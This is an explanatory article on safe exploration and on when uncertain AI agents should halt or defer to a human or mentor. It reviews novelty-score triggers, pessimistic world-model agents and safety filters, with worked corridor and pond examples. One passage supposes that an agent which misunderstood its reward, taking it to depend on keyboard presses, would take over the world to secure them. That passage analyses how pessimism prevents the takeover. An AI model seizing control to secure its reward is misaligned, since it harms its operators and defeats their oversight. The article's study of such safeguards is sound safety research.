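# When an uncertain agent should stop or ask for help: at an unfamiliar state, or before its plan leads to one

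## Two moments at which an agent can ask for help

In machine learning and robotics, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Researchers call the situation the agent's state and the rule it uses to choose an action in each state its policy. Many agents can recover from mistakes. A chess program that blunders, for example, loses one game and starts another. But a surgical robot or a self-driving car can cause harm that can't be undone. An agent that can make such errors needs a rule for when to stop acting on its own and, if someone is available, ask for help.

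A rule for when an agent should stop or ask for help can use a reactive or an anticipatory trigger. A reactive trigger stops the agent or calls for help when the present state, or the action the agent is about to take in it, is unfamiliar. An anticipatory trigger does so because of what the agent predicts its plan will lead to, even if the present state is familiar. These predictions usually come from a world model, which is a learned model of what follows from an action.

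After the alarm, a fallback has to take over. It may simply brake or retreat, or it may hand control to a mentor, which is a human or a trusted policy that shows or takes the right action on request. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, have in mind a doctor who oversees AI surgeons, or a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that their mentor only has to know a safe action and need not recognise every catastrophic one.

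### Errors from which the agent cannot recover

An agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment learns by trying things, and most mathematical guarantees for this kind of learning assume that no trial is fatal. This assumption is called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Informally, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. An exploration algorithm can then head for the states it has visited least, because the worst result of a bad visit is having to travel back. Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexamples include a model helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover from a crash by itself, and a skier who drops into a valley without a lift. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls states "escapable" if the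 agent can leave them to reach the best-rewarded part of the environment, and notes that work on safe learning often deals with "fatal" states, which break the assumption.

If the ergodicity assumption is dropped and nothing replaces it, an agent can't reliably do well. Plaut and colleagues show why with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. The agent has two untried actions, one of which brings high reward forever and the other low reward forever, and it can't tell which is which. If it ignores an action, it may miss the high reward, but if it tries one, it may receive low reward forever.

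Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a harsher result about agents that explore enough for their performance to approach the best possible in every computable environment. Unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, any given event either happens to such an agent or becomes permanently impossible for it to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The theorem concerns unlimited time and agents that rule out no computable environment in advance, so it does not predict what will happen to a particular robot. Oddly, the standard definition counts an agent that has fallen into a trap as optimal, because no policy could do better from inside the trap. An agent can therefore meet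 this kind of guarantee and still be ruined, which is why Cohen and colleagues leave the exploring to a mentor and prove a more modest guarantee for that arrangement.

Not every step that an agent cannot undo is an error. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which nobody wants to reverse, and uses a different test: whether the agent can recover the reward it has lost. Irreversibility also depends on who is acting. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) counts a state as irreversible when the agent cannot get back on its own. For example, a robot arm that pushes an object off the table is stuck, but a person can pick the object up. The agent in that paper learns to avoid such states and asks for help once it judges that it has entered one. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), too, the agent requests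 human intervention in irreversible states, or the environment imposes it. If the agent asks late in that setting, someone has to walk across the laboratory to help it.

When nobody can put the object back, the agent has to ask for help no later than the point of no return, the last state from which some available action still avoids the irreversible outcome. The agent must be able to choose that action using only what it knows. Moldovan and Abbeel describe an agent that considers two maps equally likely. Each map contains a way home after a certain step, but the routes differ, and the agent cannot tell which map is right. The step is unsafe even though a way home certainly exists. Their definition of safety therefore requires a single return policy that succeeds with a chosen probability, averaged over everything the agent thinks possible.

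### Ignorance, chance and novelty scores

Unfamiliarity is a matter of missing knowledge, which is different from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give even odds on both questions, but looking something up can settle only the one about the word. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of data or knowledge, while uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the world. They concede that an agent that must answer at once may have no use for the distinction. It is useful to an agent that can refuse or postpone the decision, as an agent with a mentor can. A mentor can supply missing knowledge but can't predict the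 toss, though a good mentor may advise against betting on it.

Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or missing knowledge depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is deterministic given enough microscopic information and random only relative to a coarser description. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues against the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In Young's example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while the label in a neighbouring region equals a hidden bit. The learner can't learn the bit from any amount of data from the first region, but it can from a single observation in the second. An agent that practises only in familiar states is in much the same position. It can't learn what unfamiliar states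 are like by practising more in familiar ones, but a mentor who has visited them can tell it in one answer.

A trigger based on epistemic uncertainty requires a numerical measure of it. A novelty score measures how far an input lies from what the agent has learned from. Plaut and colleagues use a distance between states. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, train several copies of a robot's policy on different random resamples of human demonstrations, then calculate the variance of the copies' proposed actions. Large disagreement suggests that the demonstrations did not cover the state. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, apply the same idea to predictions of what happens next, using five or ten networks depending on the task. Each network predicts a spread as well as an average,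 so they can subtract the predicted randomness from the total uncertainty to leave only the disagreement between networks.

The score can act as a trigger only once someone sets a threshold. Hoque and colleagues let the user choose the share of time steps at which the robot may request help, then set the threshold at the matching quantile of past scores. For a budget of 1 per cent, the threshold is the value that 99 per cent of past scores stayed under. Seo and colleagues calibrate theirs on held-out recordings of familiar behaviour. In a simulated car, where they could compute which states were truly unsafe, the monitor with the calibrated threshold recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states and 93 per cent of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised to 43 per cent, and lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states recognised to 85 per cent.

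Young gives a reason to doubt the scores themselves. Disagreement among separately trained networks can shrink to zero while their real ignorance is unchanged. Under a different training regime, the disagreement reflects the networks' random starting weights, at a scale the engineer chose. Setting the threshold from past scores can correct for an arbitrary scale, but not for a score that is low where it should be high.

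### One corridor, three quantities

Even with a perfect novelty score, "the agent's uncertainty" can mean the novelty of its current state, the uncertainty along its current plan, or the least uncertainty that any available plan could achieve. To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent is in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. It starts in cell 0 and plans to walk to cell 5, where the walk ends. Until then it must keep moving. It may turn round, but it cannot return from cell 4 to cell 3. The agent knows cells 0 to 3 well, and the novelty score is 0.02 in each of them. The score is 0.8 in cell 4 and 0.9 in cell 5.

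"Novelty now" is the score of the agent's current cell. A reactive trigger with a threshold of 0.5 first fires in cell 4, when the door has already locked.

Uncertainty along the current plan is the sum of the scores from the current cell onward, with each later step counting for a little less. With a multiplier of 0.9 per step, a cell's total is its own score plus 0.9 times the next cell's total, so the calculation runs backwards from the end of the plan. The total is 0.90 in cell 5, 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 1.61 in cell 4, 0.02 + 0.9 × 1.61 = 1.47 in cell 3, and so on down to 1.13 in cell 0. An anticipatory trigger with a threshold of 1.4 fires in cell 3, while the agent can still turn back. With a threshold of 1.1, it fires in cell 0, before the agent has taken a step.

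Unavoidable uncertainty is the same sum, calculated for the available plan that makes it smallest. From cell 3 the agent can turn back, and even if it then paced the familiar cells forever, the sum would be only 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.20. From cell 4 the agent can only go on to cell 5.

| Cell | Novelty now | Total along the current plan | Least total of any available plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.13 | 0.20 |
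| 1 | 0.02 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.47 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

So in cell 3 most of the 1.47 is avoidable. The agent could drop its plan and turn around without asking for help, so it has a reason to ask only if it wants something from the far side of the door. In cell 4 the total for the current plan equals the lowest total, so changing the plan gains nothing.

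It is tempting to conclude that an agent should ask for help only when its uncertainty is unavoidable. But the least total jumps in cell 4, the same cell in which the novelty score jumps, and a trigger that applied it to the present state would be exactly as late as the reactive one. Seo and colleagues get round this by testing the state to which the proposed action would lead. Their safety value also works with the worst moment on the route where the table has a sum:

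V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

If we ignore hazards that the robot already knows, the margin is the threshold minus the novelty score, up to a scale factor, and the maximum represents the agent's best effort. With a threshold of 0.5, the margin is 0.48 in cells 0 to 3, −0.3 in cell 4 and −0.4 in cell 5. V is therefore 0.48 in cells 0 to 3, because the agent can always stay among them, and −0.4 in cells 4 and 5. The system raises no alarm in cells 0, 1 or 2. When the agent in cell 3 proposes to step forward, the system tests cell 4, finds a negative value and blocks the step. The full rule lets the agent proceed if the predicted next state is safe, switches to the fallback action if it is not, and halts the agent if even the fallback action is too uncertain. In the corridor, this rule turns the agent round in cell 3 and halts it in cell 4.

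Ebtekar and Cohen reach a similar division of labour by a different method. Their agent evaluates plans under deliberately pessimistic beliefs and follows the one it values most, but it defers to a mentor when the predicted value of that plan falls below a fixed threshold.

The corridor example favors the anticipatory trigger because it scores only the novelty of cells. If the score also covered the proposed action, the never-attempted step from cell 3 to cell 4 would look unfamiliar, and a reactive trigger would fire in cell 3, in time. But this works only because the one-way door is right where the unfamiliar cells begin. If the door were one cell earlier, so that the step from cell 2 to cell 3 was one-way and cell 3 led only forward, the reactive trigger would still fire in cell 3, which would be too late.

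But the anticipatory trigger, with its threshold of 1.4, does the same. The totals along the current plan do not change, because they contain no information about doors. The least total in cell 3 rises from 0.20 to 1.47, and the value V changes with it, so a test on the next state would block the step out of cell 2, but only if the world model represented the door.

### Misses, false alarms and lead time

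Suppose that cell 5 in the original corridor is an open lift shaft and the point of no return is cell 3. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and that point. It is three steps for the threshold of 1.1, zero for the threshold of 1.4, and minus one for the reactive trigger. The reactive trigger therefore produces a miss, which is an irreversible error without a timely alarm before it. A lead time of zero is enough if the fallback acts at once. People are slower, and Hoque and colleagues include the handover delay, in time steps, in their measure of the burden on a human supervisor. If a person needs two steps to take over while the robot keeps walking, the alarm must come by cell 1, which requires a threshold below 1.23.

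Suppose instead that cell 5 is an ordinary storeroom. Then all of these alarms are false alarms, meaning that the agent stops or asks for help where it would have done acceptably alone. The alarm in cell 0 would be false even with the lift shaft in place if the agent would have turned round at the door anyway. None of the three quantities distinguishes the shaft from the storeroom, because they measure what the agent does not know, and they can be as high for something harmless as for something deadly.

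Alarms based on novelty also fail to detect dangers in familiar situations. Hoque and colleagues give the example of bringing an eating utensil close to a person's mouth, which leaves little room for error even if a robot may have practised it many times. If cell 2 contained a narrow ledge, the cell's novelty score would still be 0.02, and the agent could fall off without triggering an alarm. To address this, Hoque and colleagues use a risk critic, a learned function that estimates the probability of later failure from a state and an action.

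Plaut and colleagues take the reactive position that the agent should ask for help whenever its current situation is unlike anything it has experienced. Ebtekar and Cohen, and Seo and colleagues, develop different versions of the anticipatory position, in which the agent should give up control before it reaches a future that it predicts will be bad or finds hard to predict. Hoque and colleagues hold that the agent should ask for help in novel states, and also in familiar ones when a risk critic estimates a high chance of failure.

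## Asking when the plan could turn out badly

An agent with a mentor could take only the actions that the mentor has already taken in the current state, and otherwise ask. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, accept this simple rule for a weak agent in a simple environment. But in a complex environment the agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, so it would almost always have to ask. And if the environment changes, an action that was once safe in a state may no longer be safe there. Plaut and colleagues use a distance between states, which lets the agent treat similar states alike but doesn't help when a state has become dangerous and still looks the same.

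Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that keeps a collection of complete theories of how the world works, instead of measuring familiarity. It calculates how each plan would fare under whichever credible theory is worst for that plan, then picks the plan that fares best. This is a theoretical case for judging whole futures rather than present states, although the agent's requests for help provide less of the protection than one might expect.

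### The worst case among the credible worlds

Each theory is a world-model that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the next action. The agent starts with a prior weight for each model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so a model gains weight if it gave a high probability to what happened.

The designer chooses a number β between 0 and 1. At every step the agent ranks the models by their current weight and adds them to a set, heaviest first, until the total weight in the set exceeds β. Each model in the set predicts a value for each plan, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A plan's pessimistic value is the lowest of these predictions. The agent prefers the plan with the highest pessimistic value, Y:

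Y = max over plans of ( min over models in the set of the plan's value )

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a frozen pond (plan A) or go round by the road (plan B). It has four world-models, which differ about the weather.

| World-model | Weight | Running total | Plan A (pond) | Plan B (road) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard frost | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Light frost | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
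| Thaw | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Flood | 0.02 | 1.00 | not needed | not needed |

With β = 0.95, the set contains both frosts and the thaw. The worst case is 0.1 for the pond and 0.4 for the road, so the robot prefers the road and Y is 0.4. With β = 0.85, the set contains only the two frosts. The worst case is 0.8 for the pond and 0.5 for the road, so the robot crosses the pond and Y is 0.8. A robot that maximised its average value over all four models would also cross the pond, because the average is at least 0.798 for the pond and at most 0.502 for the road, whatever the flood would do. At β = 0.95, the thaw reverses that decision even though its weight is only 8 per cent.

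Familiarity still affects this agent indirectly. Where the agent has often seen what happens, models that predicted something else have lost their weight, so the remaining ones agree and the worst case is close to the truth. Cohen and Hutter prove a version of this, in which the predictions of every model in the set converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities for what the agent goes on to experience. The models can still differ about courses of action that nobody has tried, and there the agent uses the most pessimistic one. It therefore avoids novelty while planning, without computing a novelty score. In the corridor from the earlier example, a credible model with a lift shaft in cell 5 would lower the value of walking there while the agent was still in cell 0.

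### The request for help is mostly a way to explore

An agent this cautious would learn little if left alone. If the robot always takes the road, it may never find out that the pond is safe in a hard frost. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor and a rule for when to defer to it. At every step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior, each with probability equal to its weight. It calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world from now on, and draws a random positive number Z, the noise. The agent defers if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero.

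Suppose the draw gives X = 0.7 and the noise Z is uniform between 0 and 2. With β = 0.95, the robot defers if Z is below 0.3, which happens with probability 0.15. With β = 0.85, Y is already 0.8, so no positive noise can make the robot defer.

The more pessimistic robot has already decided against the pond, and in 85 cases out of 100 it takes the road without asking. In the other 15 it lets the mentor choose, because the mentor may know something better than a plan worth 0.4. The less pessimistic robot doesn't ask at all, even though it is about to drive onto ice that has an 8 per cent chance of thawing. So the safety comes mainly from the cautious plan, and letting the mentor choose provides the exploration that pessimism discourages.

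The rule gives weak protection if no cautious plan exists. Suppose the thaw model assigned both the pond and the road a value of 0.01. With β = 0.95 and the same X, the robot would defer with probability 0.345 and otherwise carry out a plan that it thinks could be almost worthless. It is certain to defer only when Y is exactly zero. Smaller noise would make deferring more likely, but Cohen and Hutter's analysis requires noise that sometimes exceeds 1. Since X cannot exceed 1, the robot always has some chance of acting alone when Y is above zero. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent uses a fixed threshold, which makes the request for help itself a safeguard.

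### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's own plan eventually approaches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy. They argue by contradiction, supposing that the mentor's policy is better by some fixed margin again and again. The agent would then keep deferring with at least some fixed probability and see where the mentor's actions lead, so its credible models would come to make similar predictions about them. Imitating the mentor would then have a high pessimistic value. Since the agent always picks the plan with the highest pessimistic value, its own plan could not keep falling short by that margin. The argument needs noise that can come arbitrarily close to zero, because otherwise the agent could ignore a small gap forever.

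The probability of deferring goes to zero for a related reason. Once the agent's plan is about as good as anything the mentor might offer, X rarely exceeds Y by more than the noise.

The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1/2. For every β, the agent's long-run share of the better action stays above one half. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent avoids every action the mentor would never take also approaches 1, provided that a sufficiently simple computation can identify such actions. The agent can therefore choose the better action more often than the mentor does, while probably taking only actions the mentor might take.

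### Events without precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent probably never causes such an event for the first time, even if nobody has described the event to the agent or knows that it is possible.

To prove this, Cohen and Hutter construct a copy of the true world that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event occurs, no observation can distinguish the copy from the true world, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If the copy is in the set, any action that triggers the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then picks an action with a positive value or, if there is none, defers. Real rewards must always stay above some positive minimum so that zero can indicate an imagined disaster.

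The same mechanism helps when the agent could misunderstand what its reward depends on. Cohen's accompanying post, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, considers two world-models. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied the human operators are, and in the other it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that put enough weight on the keyboard model would take over the world, if it could, to make sure the right keys were pressed. If both models are in the set, a takeover has a low pessimistic value, because it leaves the operators dissatisfied and so earns little reward under the first model. The better plan is to satisfy the operators so that they press the right keys themselves.

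The theorem also comes with a number. If w is the prior weight of the doomed twin, then

probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

With β = 0.95, this is uninformative unless w is above 0.05. If w is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor-led actions beforehand can raise the true model's weight, but the twin's weight rises in proportion. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit of description, the twin for an event that takes 20 bits to describe has about a millionth of the true model's weight, however long the mentor leads. A guarantee against a more complicated catastrophe therefore requires a β closer to 1.

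An agent that pessimistic would also avoid many new but harmless situations, because it can't rule out disaster in those either. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The mentor can also remove this protection by setting a precedent. If the mentor once crosses the pond safely in a thaw, that refutes the twin model that predicted zero reward after such a crossing, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will avoid doing the same.

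The theorem also doesn't ensure that the robot defers early enough, because it makes an exception for events that occur while the mentor is choosing the action. Suppose the event is that the ice breaks, and the robot is already in the middle of the pond, where every move will break it. The twin assigns zero to every move, so the robot defers, and the mentor takes control just before the robot sinks. The robot is lost even though the theorem holds. Cohen and Hutter say the event will probably never happen, but they assume a mentor who would not cause it, and by this point no mentor could avoid it.

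The theorem protects the robot in time only if the unprecedented event is an action before the point of no return, such as driving onto the ice in a thaw, and the robot's history contains enough information to recognise it. If the robot has crossed the pond all winter and has no sign of the thaw, driving onto the ice does not count as unprecedented. The robot may still stay off the pond because a credible model predicts a thaw, as in the worked example with β = 0.95, but that depends on the values of the alternatives, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

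### What the proofs assume

All of these results require the true world to be among the agent's models. If every model in the set wrongly includes an intact bridge on the road, the worst case will include the bridge too, and so will the world drawn for the mentor comparison. The safety theorem also requires the set to contain the doomed twins. Cohen and Hutter include every model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory, so their set contains a twin for every event that is simple enough to detect within related limits. A real system with a few learned models, such as the five or ten networks of Seo and colleagues, is unlikely to contain a twin for any particular catastrophe.

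A collection that large makes the calculation impossible in practice, as Cohen and Hutter acknowledge. Their approximate algorithm enumerates every possible history up to a planning horizon. With two actions, two observations, two reward levels, a tolerated error of 0.01, and each later reward counting for 0.99 of the one before, the horizon is 459 steps and there are more than 10^414 histories. The algorithm also differs slightly from the definition because it takes a new minimum over the models at every step of the look-ahead. The worst case can therefore switch between models partway through, which can only make the estimate more pessimistic.

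The guarantee that the probability of asking for help goes to zero sets no limit on how long this takes. An agent that deferred half the time for a billion steps and only then became self-sufficient would satisfy it. The total number of requests could also be infinite. If the probability fell as 1/√t, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop asking altogether. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they note that traps rule out bounds on lost reward in fully general environments.

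Plaut and colleagues have a different objection to the result about matching the mentor. The result compares the agent with a mentor who starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent already in a trap can satisfy it, just as it can satisfy the standard definition of optimality. This is a fair criticism of that result alone, which holds even for small values of β. Cohen and Hutter need the separate safety theorem to show that ruin is unlikely. That theorem limits the probability of particular unprecedented events, but not the total reward the agent may lose through its mistakes.

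### Finite bounds in smaller worlds

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, obtains a bound that does count earlier mistakes, by assuming a much smaller world. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent has finitely many hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor (which Kosoy calls the advisor). The advisor can be quite mediocre, but it must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than some minimum ε.

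The agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and, for a fixed period, follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would have some chance of taking the same action under every surviving hypothesis. If so, the agent acts, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If the advisor would never take the action under at least one of those hypotheses, the agent delegates the step and observes what the advisor does. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

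Suppose this agent had the beliefs in the table, and that a sane advisor would never drive onto the pond in a thaw. With η = 0.05, the agent has discarded the flood but not the thaw, so it must delegate if it wants to cross the pond, whereas the pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 deferred with probability 0.15. With η = 0.10, the agent discards the thaw too and can cross alone. The threshold η therefore works roughly as 1 − β does for the pessimist, but here the request itself keeps the robot off the ice. The agent checks only the present state and the proposed action, as in a reactive trigger. The foresight comes from the advisor, whose possible choices already reflect where each action leads.

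Each delegation teaches the agent something about which hypothesis is true, and with N equally likely hypotheses it has only a limited amount to learn. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most on the order of ln N / (ηε), provided the agent doesn't discard the true hypothesis by bad luck. A smaller η makes discarding it less likely but increases the number of delegations.

Kosoy balances the two according to how far ahead the agent looks. If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before it, the effective horizon is about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. The agent's average reward then falls short of the best possible policy's by at most on the order of H^(−1/4), and it delegates on the order of H^(1/4) times. A horizon 10,000 times longer reduces the bound on the average loss to a tenth and allows ten times as many delegations.

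These bounds are finite but not yet practical. Up to an unspecified constant, H must exceed N^6 times several other factors before the worst-case bound on the loss becomes informative. N^6 is a million for ten hypotheses and 10^18 for a thousand. The designer must also set η and the length of each stretch in advance for a particular γ.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) lets the learner request rollouts instead of handing over a decision. The learner specifies a policy and receives samples of what happens when that policy runs, so whoever provides them doesn't need to know the right action. In a large class of environments with regions that the agent cannot leave, the algorithm loses reward of the order of √T over T steps and requests only of the order of log T steps of rollout. For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of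 T is about 14, again leaving out the constants. Plaut and colleagues note that the bound on lost reward includes a quantity that depends on the environment, and that the bound grows in proportion to the number of states, which must be finite.

Requesting a rollout is the most direct way to judge a plan before following it. But the policy may lead into the trap, so someone has to run it in a simulator or on expendable equipment. Kosoy is concerned with spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, where a simulation may leave out details that matter. An advisor who takes over the real system can avoid the trap but gives the agent no direct evidence of what happens inside it.

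### Cheaper forms of pessimism

Cohen and Hutter hope that tractable approximations will preserve their results in practice. The software project *Pessimistic Agents* explores one based on distributional Q-learning, a method that estimates a range of possible future rewards for each action instead of only the average. This approximation doesn't have to plan through every history in every world-model, but it also lacks the doomed twins on which the safety proof depends, so it needs separate evidence that it avoids unprecedented events. Approximations that use neural networks to look a limited number of steps ahead need such evidence too.

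*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a post written after the 2020 paper, proposes making an agent pessimistic about only certain questions and neutral about risk in everything else. For example, its designers could use a set of truths and lies to make it pessimistic about whether it is telling a lie. Such an agent could try a new road without assuming the worst about it. But its designers would have to know in advance which failures to worry about, and Cohen and Hutter's agent was meant to remove that need.

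## Looking ahead with a learned model

A robot that works from camera images cannot weigh every computable world as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, so it usually has a single world model, trained on recordings of past behaviour, and some estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. When the robot considers a plan, it has an uncertainty for each predicted step and must turn these into one number that it can compare with a threshold before it acts. It can add the uncertainties up, or it can keep only the worst one and work out whether any available action would avoid it, and the two methods can lead to different decisions about the same plan.

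### Adding up the uncertainty

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derive a sum of this kind for an agent that is learning how much reward its actions bring. They start from the ordinary Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the expected value of whatever the agent does next. Uncertainty about that value follows a similar equation:

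u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + expected u(next state, next action)

The first term, ν, is the local uncertainty, which measures how uncertain the agent is about the immediate reward and the next state for action a in state s. The second term averages over the next states that are possible under the agent's beliefs and the actions its policy would choose there. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is never smaller than the variance of the agent's beliefs about the action's total reward.

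Under simple assumptions, the local uncertainty is at most a constant divided by the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. An action it has tried a hundred times there therefore has little local uncertainty. But u can still be high for that action if it leads to a state the agent has rarely visited, which makes the equation useful for an anticipatory trigger.

If later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step, the second term is multiplied by γ², because variance is measured in squared units. For example, a later reward that is equally likely to be 90 or 110 has a variance of 100. With γ = 0.9, the two possible rewards become 81 and 99, and the variance falls to 0.9² × 100 = 81.

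The equation adds variances because the standard deviations of independent uncertainties don't sum to the standard deviation of the total. Suppose an agent is unsure about the rewards at ten successive steps, independently and with a variance of 0.1 each. The total then has a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding the ten standard deviations instead would give 3.16, greatly overstating the uncertainty of the long route. O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated a choice between one immediate reward and a chain of ten smaller ones. The agent that added standard deviations took much longer to discover that the immediate reward was better.

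They devised the equation for exploration. Their agent adds a random bonus, scaled by the square root of u, to each action's estimated value, so it tends to try actions with uncertain consequences. Replacing the usual random exploration with this rule in DQN, a program that learns to play Atari games, improved performance on 51 of 57 games. A safety trigger would instead call for help when u is high. The Atari results are weak evidence for that use, because they show only that u is a good guide to where an agent can learn, in games where losing is harmless. Since u is an upper bound, it can also be too high, which would lead an explorer to waste some visits and a trigger to raise false alarms.

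The proof also assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy and never revisits a state within an episode. Neither assumption holds in the Atari experiments, and O'Donoghue and colleagues call that version of the method a heuristic.

### How a sum can mislead

In the corridor example, with a multiplier of 0.9 per step, the total was 1.47 at the last cell from which the agent could turn back. An endless gravel path that is harmless but slightly unfamiliar, with a novelty score of 0.15 at every step, has a total of 0.15 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.5, so it looks worse than the one-way door. The threshold of 1.4, which stopped the agent in time in the corridor, would also stop it on any such gravel path with at least 26 steps ahead.

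If the scores were variances, the correct multiplier would be 0.81. The gravel path would then total 0.79 and the cell before the door 1.26, which is the right order. But a harmless path with a score of 0.24 per step would again total more than the cell before the door. The smaller multiplier also makes the agent more short-sighted, because uncertainty ten steps away counts for only 12 per cent of its size, compared with 35 per cent when the multiplier is 0.9.

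A rule that uses only the worst score handles this case correctly, because the worst score is 0.15 on the gravel and 0.9 in the corridor. That rule suits dangers that depend on a single step, but a sum is better for dangers that build up gradually. If each step on the gravel carried an independent 2 per cent chance of a fatal slip, fifty steps would carry a 64 per cent chance. A sum would reflect that increase, whereas the worst score would be the same for fifty steps as for one.

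Both methods' estimates are least reliable in regions the agent has never visited, where a safety trigger most depends on them. Nobody can calculate the exact quantities in a large environment, so a network learns them by bootstrapping, which means that its training target for one state includes its own estimate for the next state. The recordings correct that estimate only if they contain what happened in the next state. Otherwise, the error remains and spreads back to the states that lead there.

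Checking such an estimate against itself doesn't help much. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested ACoFi, a method that becomes more cautious when a learned safety value differs from its own bootstrapped target. A simulated car entered a slippery patch that made it go 1.5 times as fast as in training. The measured difference stayed at zero for several steps because the value and its target came from the same mistaken world model, and the car crashed.

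### Remembering the worst moment

Seo and colleagues' system, UNISafe, uses the worst moment. It is a safety filter, a system that checks every action another policy proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. It calculates its safety value V, described earlier, using reachability analysis, which separates the states from which some course of action avoids failure from those in which failure is inevitable. If the world model is right, V is positive in the first group and negative in the second.

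The calculation also yields a fallback policy, which always chooses the action with the highest V. So a safety filter, unlike an alarm, also provides a suggested next action.

To train the network that estimates V, Seo and colleagues use a discounted version of the earlier equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × margin(s) + γ × min{ margin(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

A γ below 1 guarantees that repeated updates settle on a single answer. For the robot arm tasks, γ rises from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training. A γ that high would make a sum useless, since the harmless gravel path would total 1,500. With a threshold of 0.5, V on the gravel stays at 0.35 for any γ, because repeating the same margin doesn't lower the minimum. The method can therefore look far ahead without penalising a plan for being long.

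All of this training takes place in the world model's predictions. The model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action changes that list. The learner starts from states in the recordings and tries actions for up to 30 predicted steps, so it can learn how accidents develop without causing any.

But the predictions may be wrong in situations the recordings rarely cover. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that must avoid a rectangular area. None of the training images showed the car inside the rectangle, and when they had the model predict a drive into it, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. A V trained on such predictions would rate the drive as safe.

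UNISafe therefore counts an unfamiliar transition as a failure in itself. Its full margin is the smaller of the novelty margin from the corridor example and the output of a classifier trained on labelled accidents. The drive into the rectangle gets a negative margin as soon as it becomes unfamiliar, so it still counts as a failure despite the imaginary jump to safety.

The designers still have to supply the labelled accidents before training. *AnySafe* (2025) relaxes this requirement by letting the user specify, while the robot is running, what it should avoid. During training, any image from the recordings can serve as the failure to avoid. Other states count as the same failure if their similarity to it exceeds a calibrated threshold.

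### Disagreement and its threshold

The jump to safety also explains why UNISafe scores a transition, meaning a state together with an action, and not just the predicted state. In that example, the predicted state looks familiar and only the step that supposedly led to it is strange.

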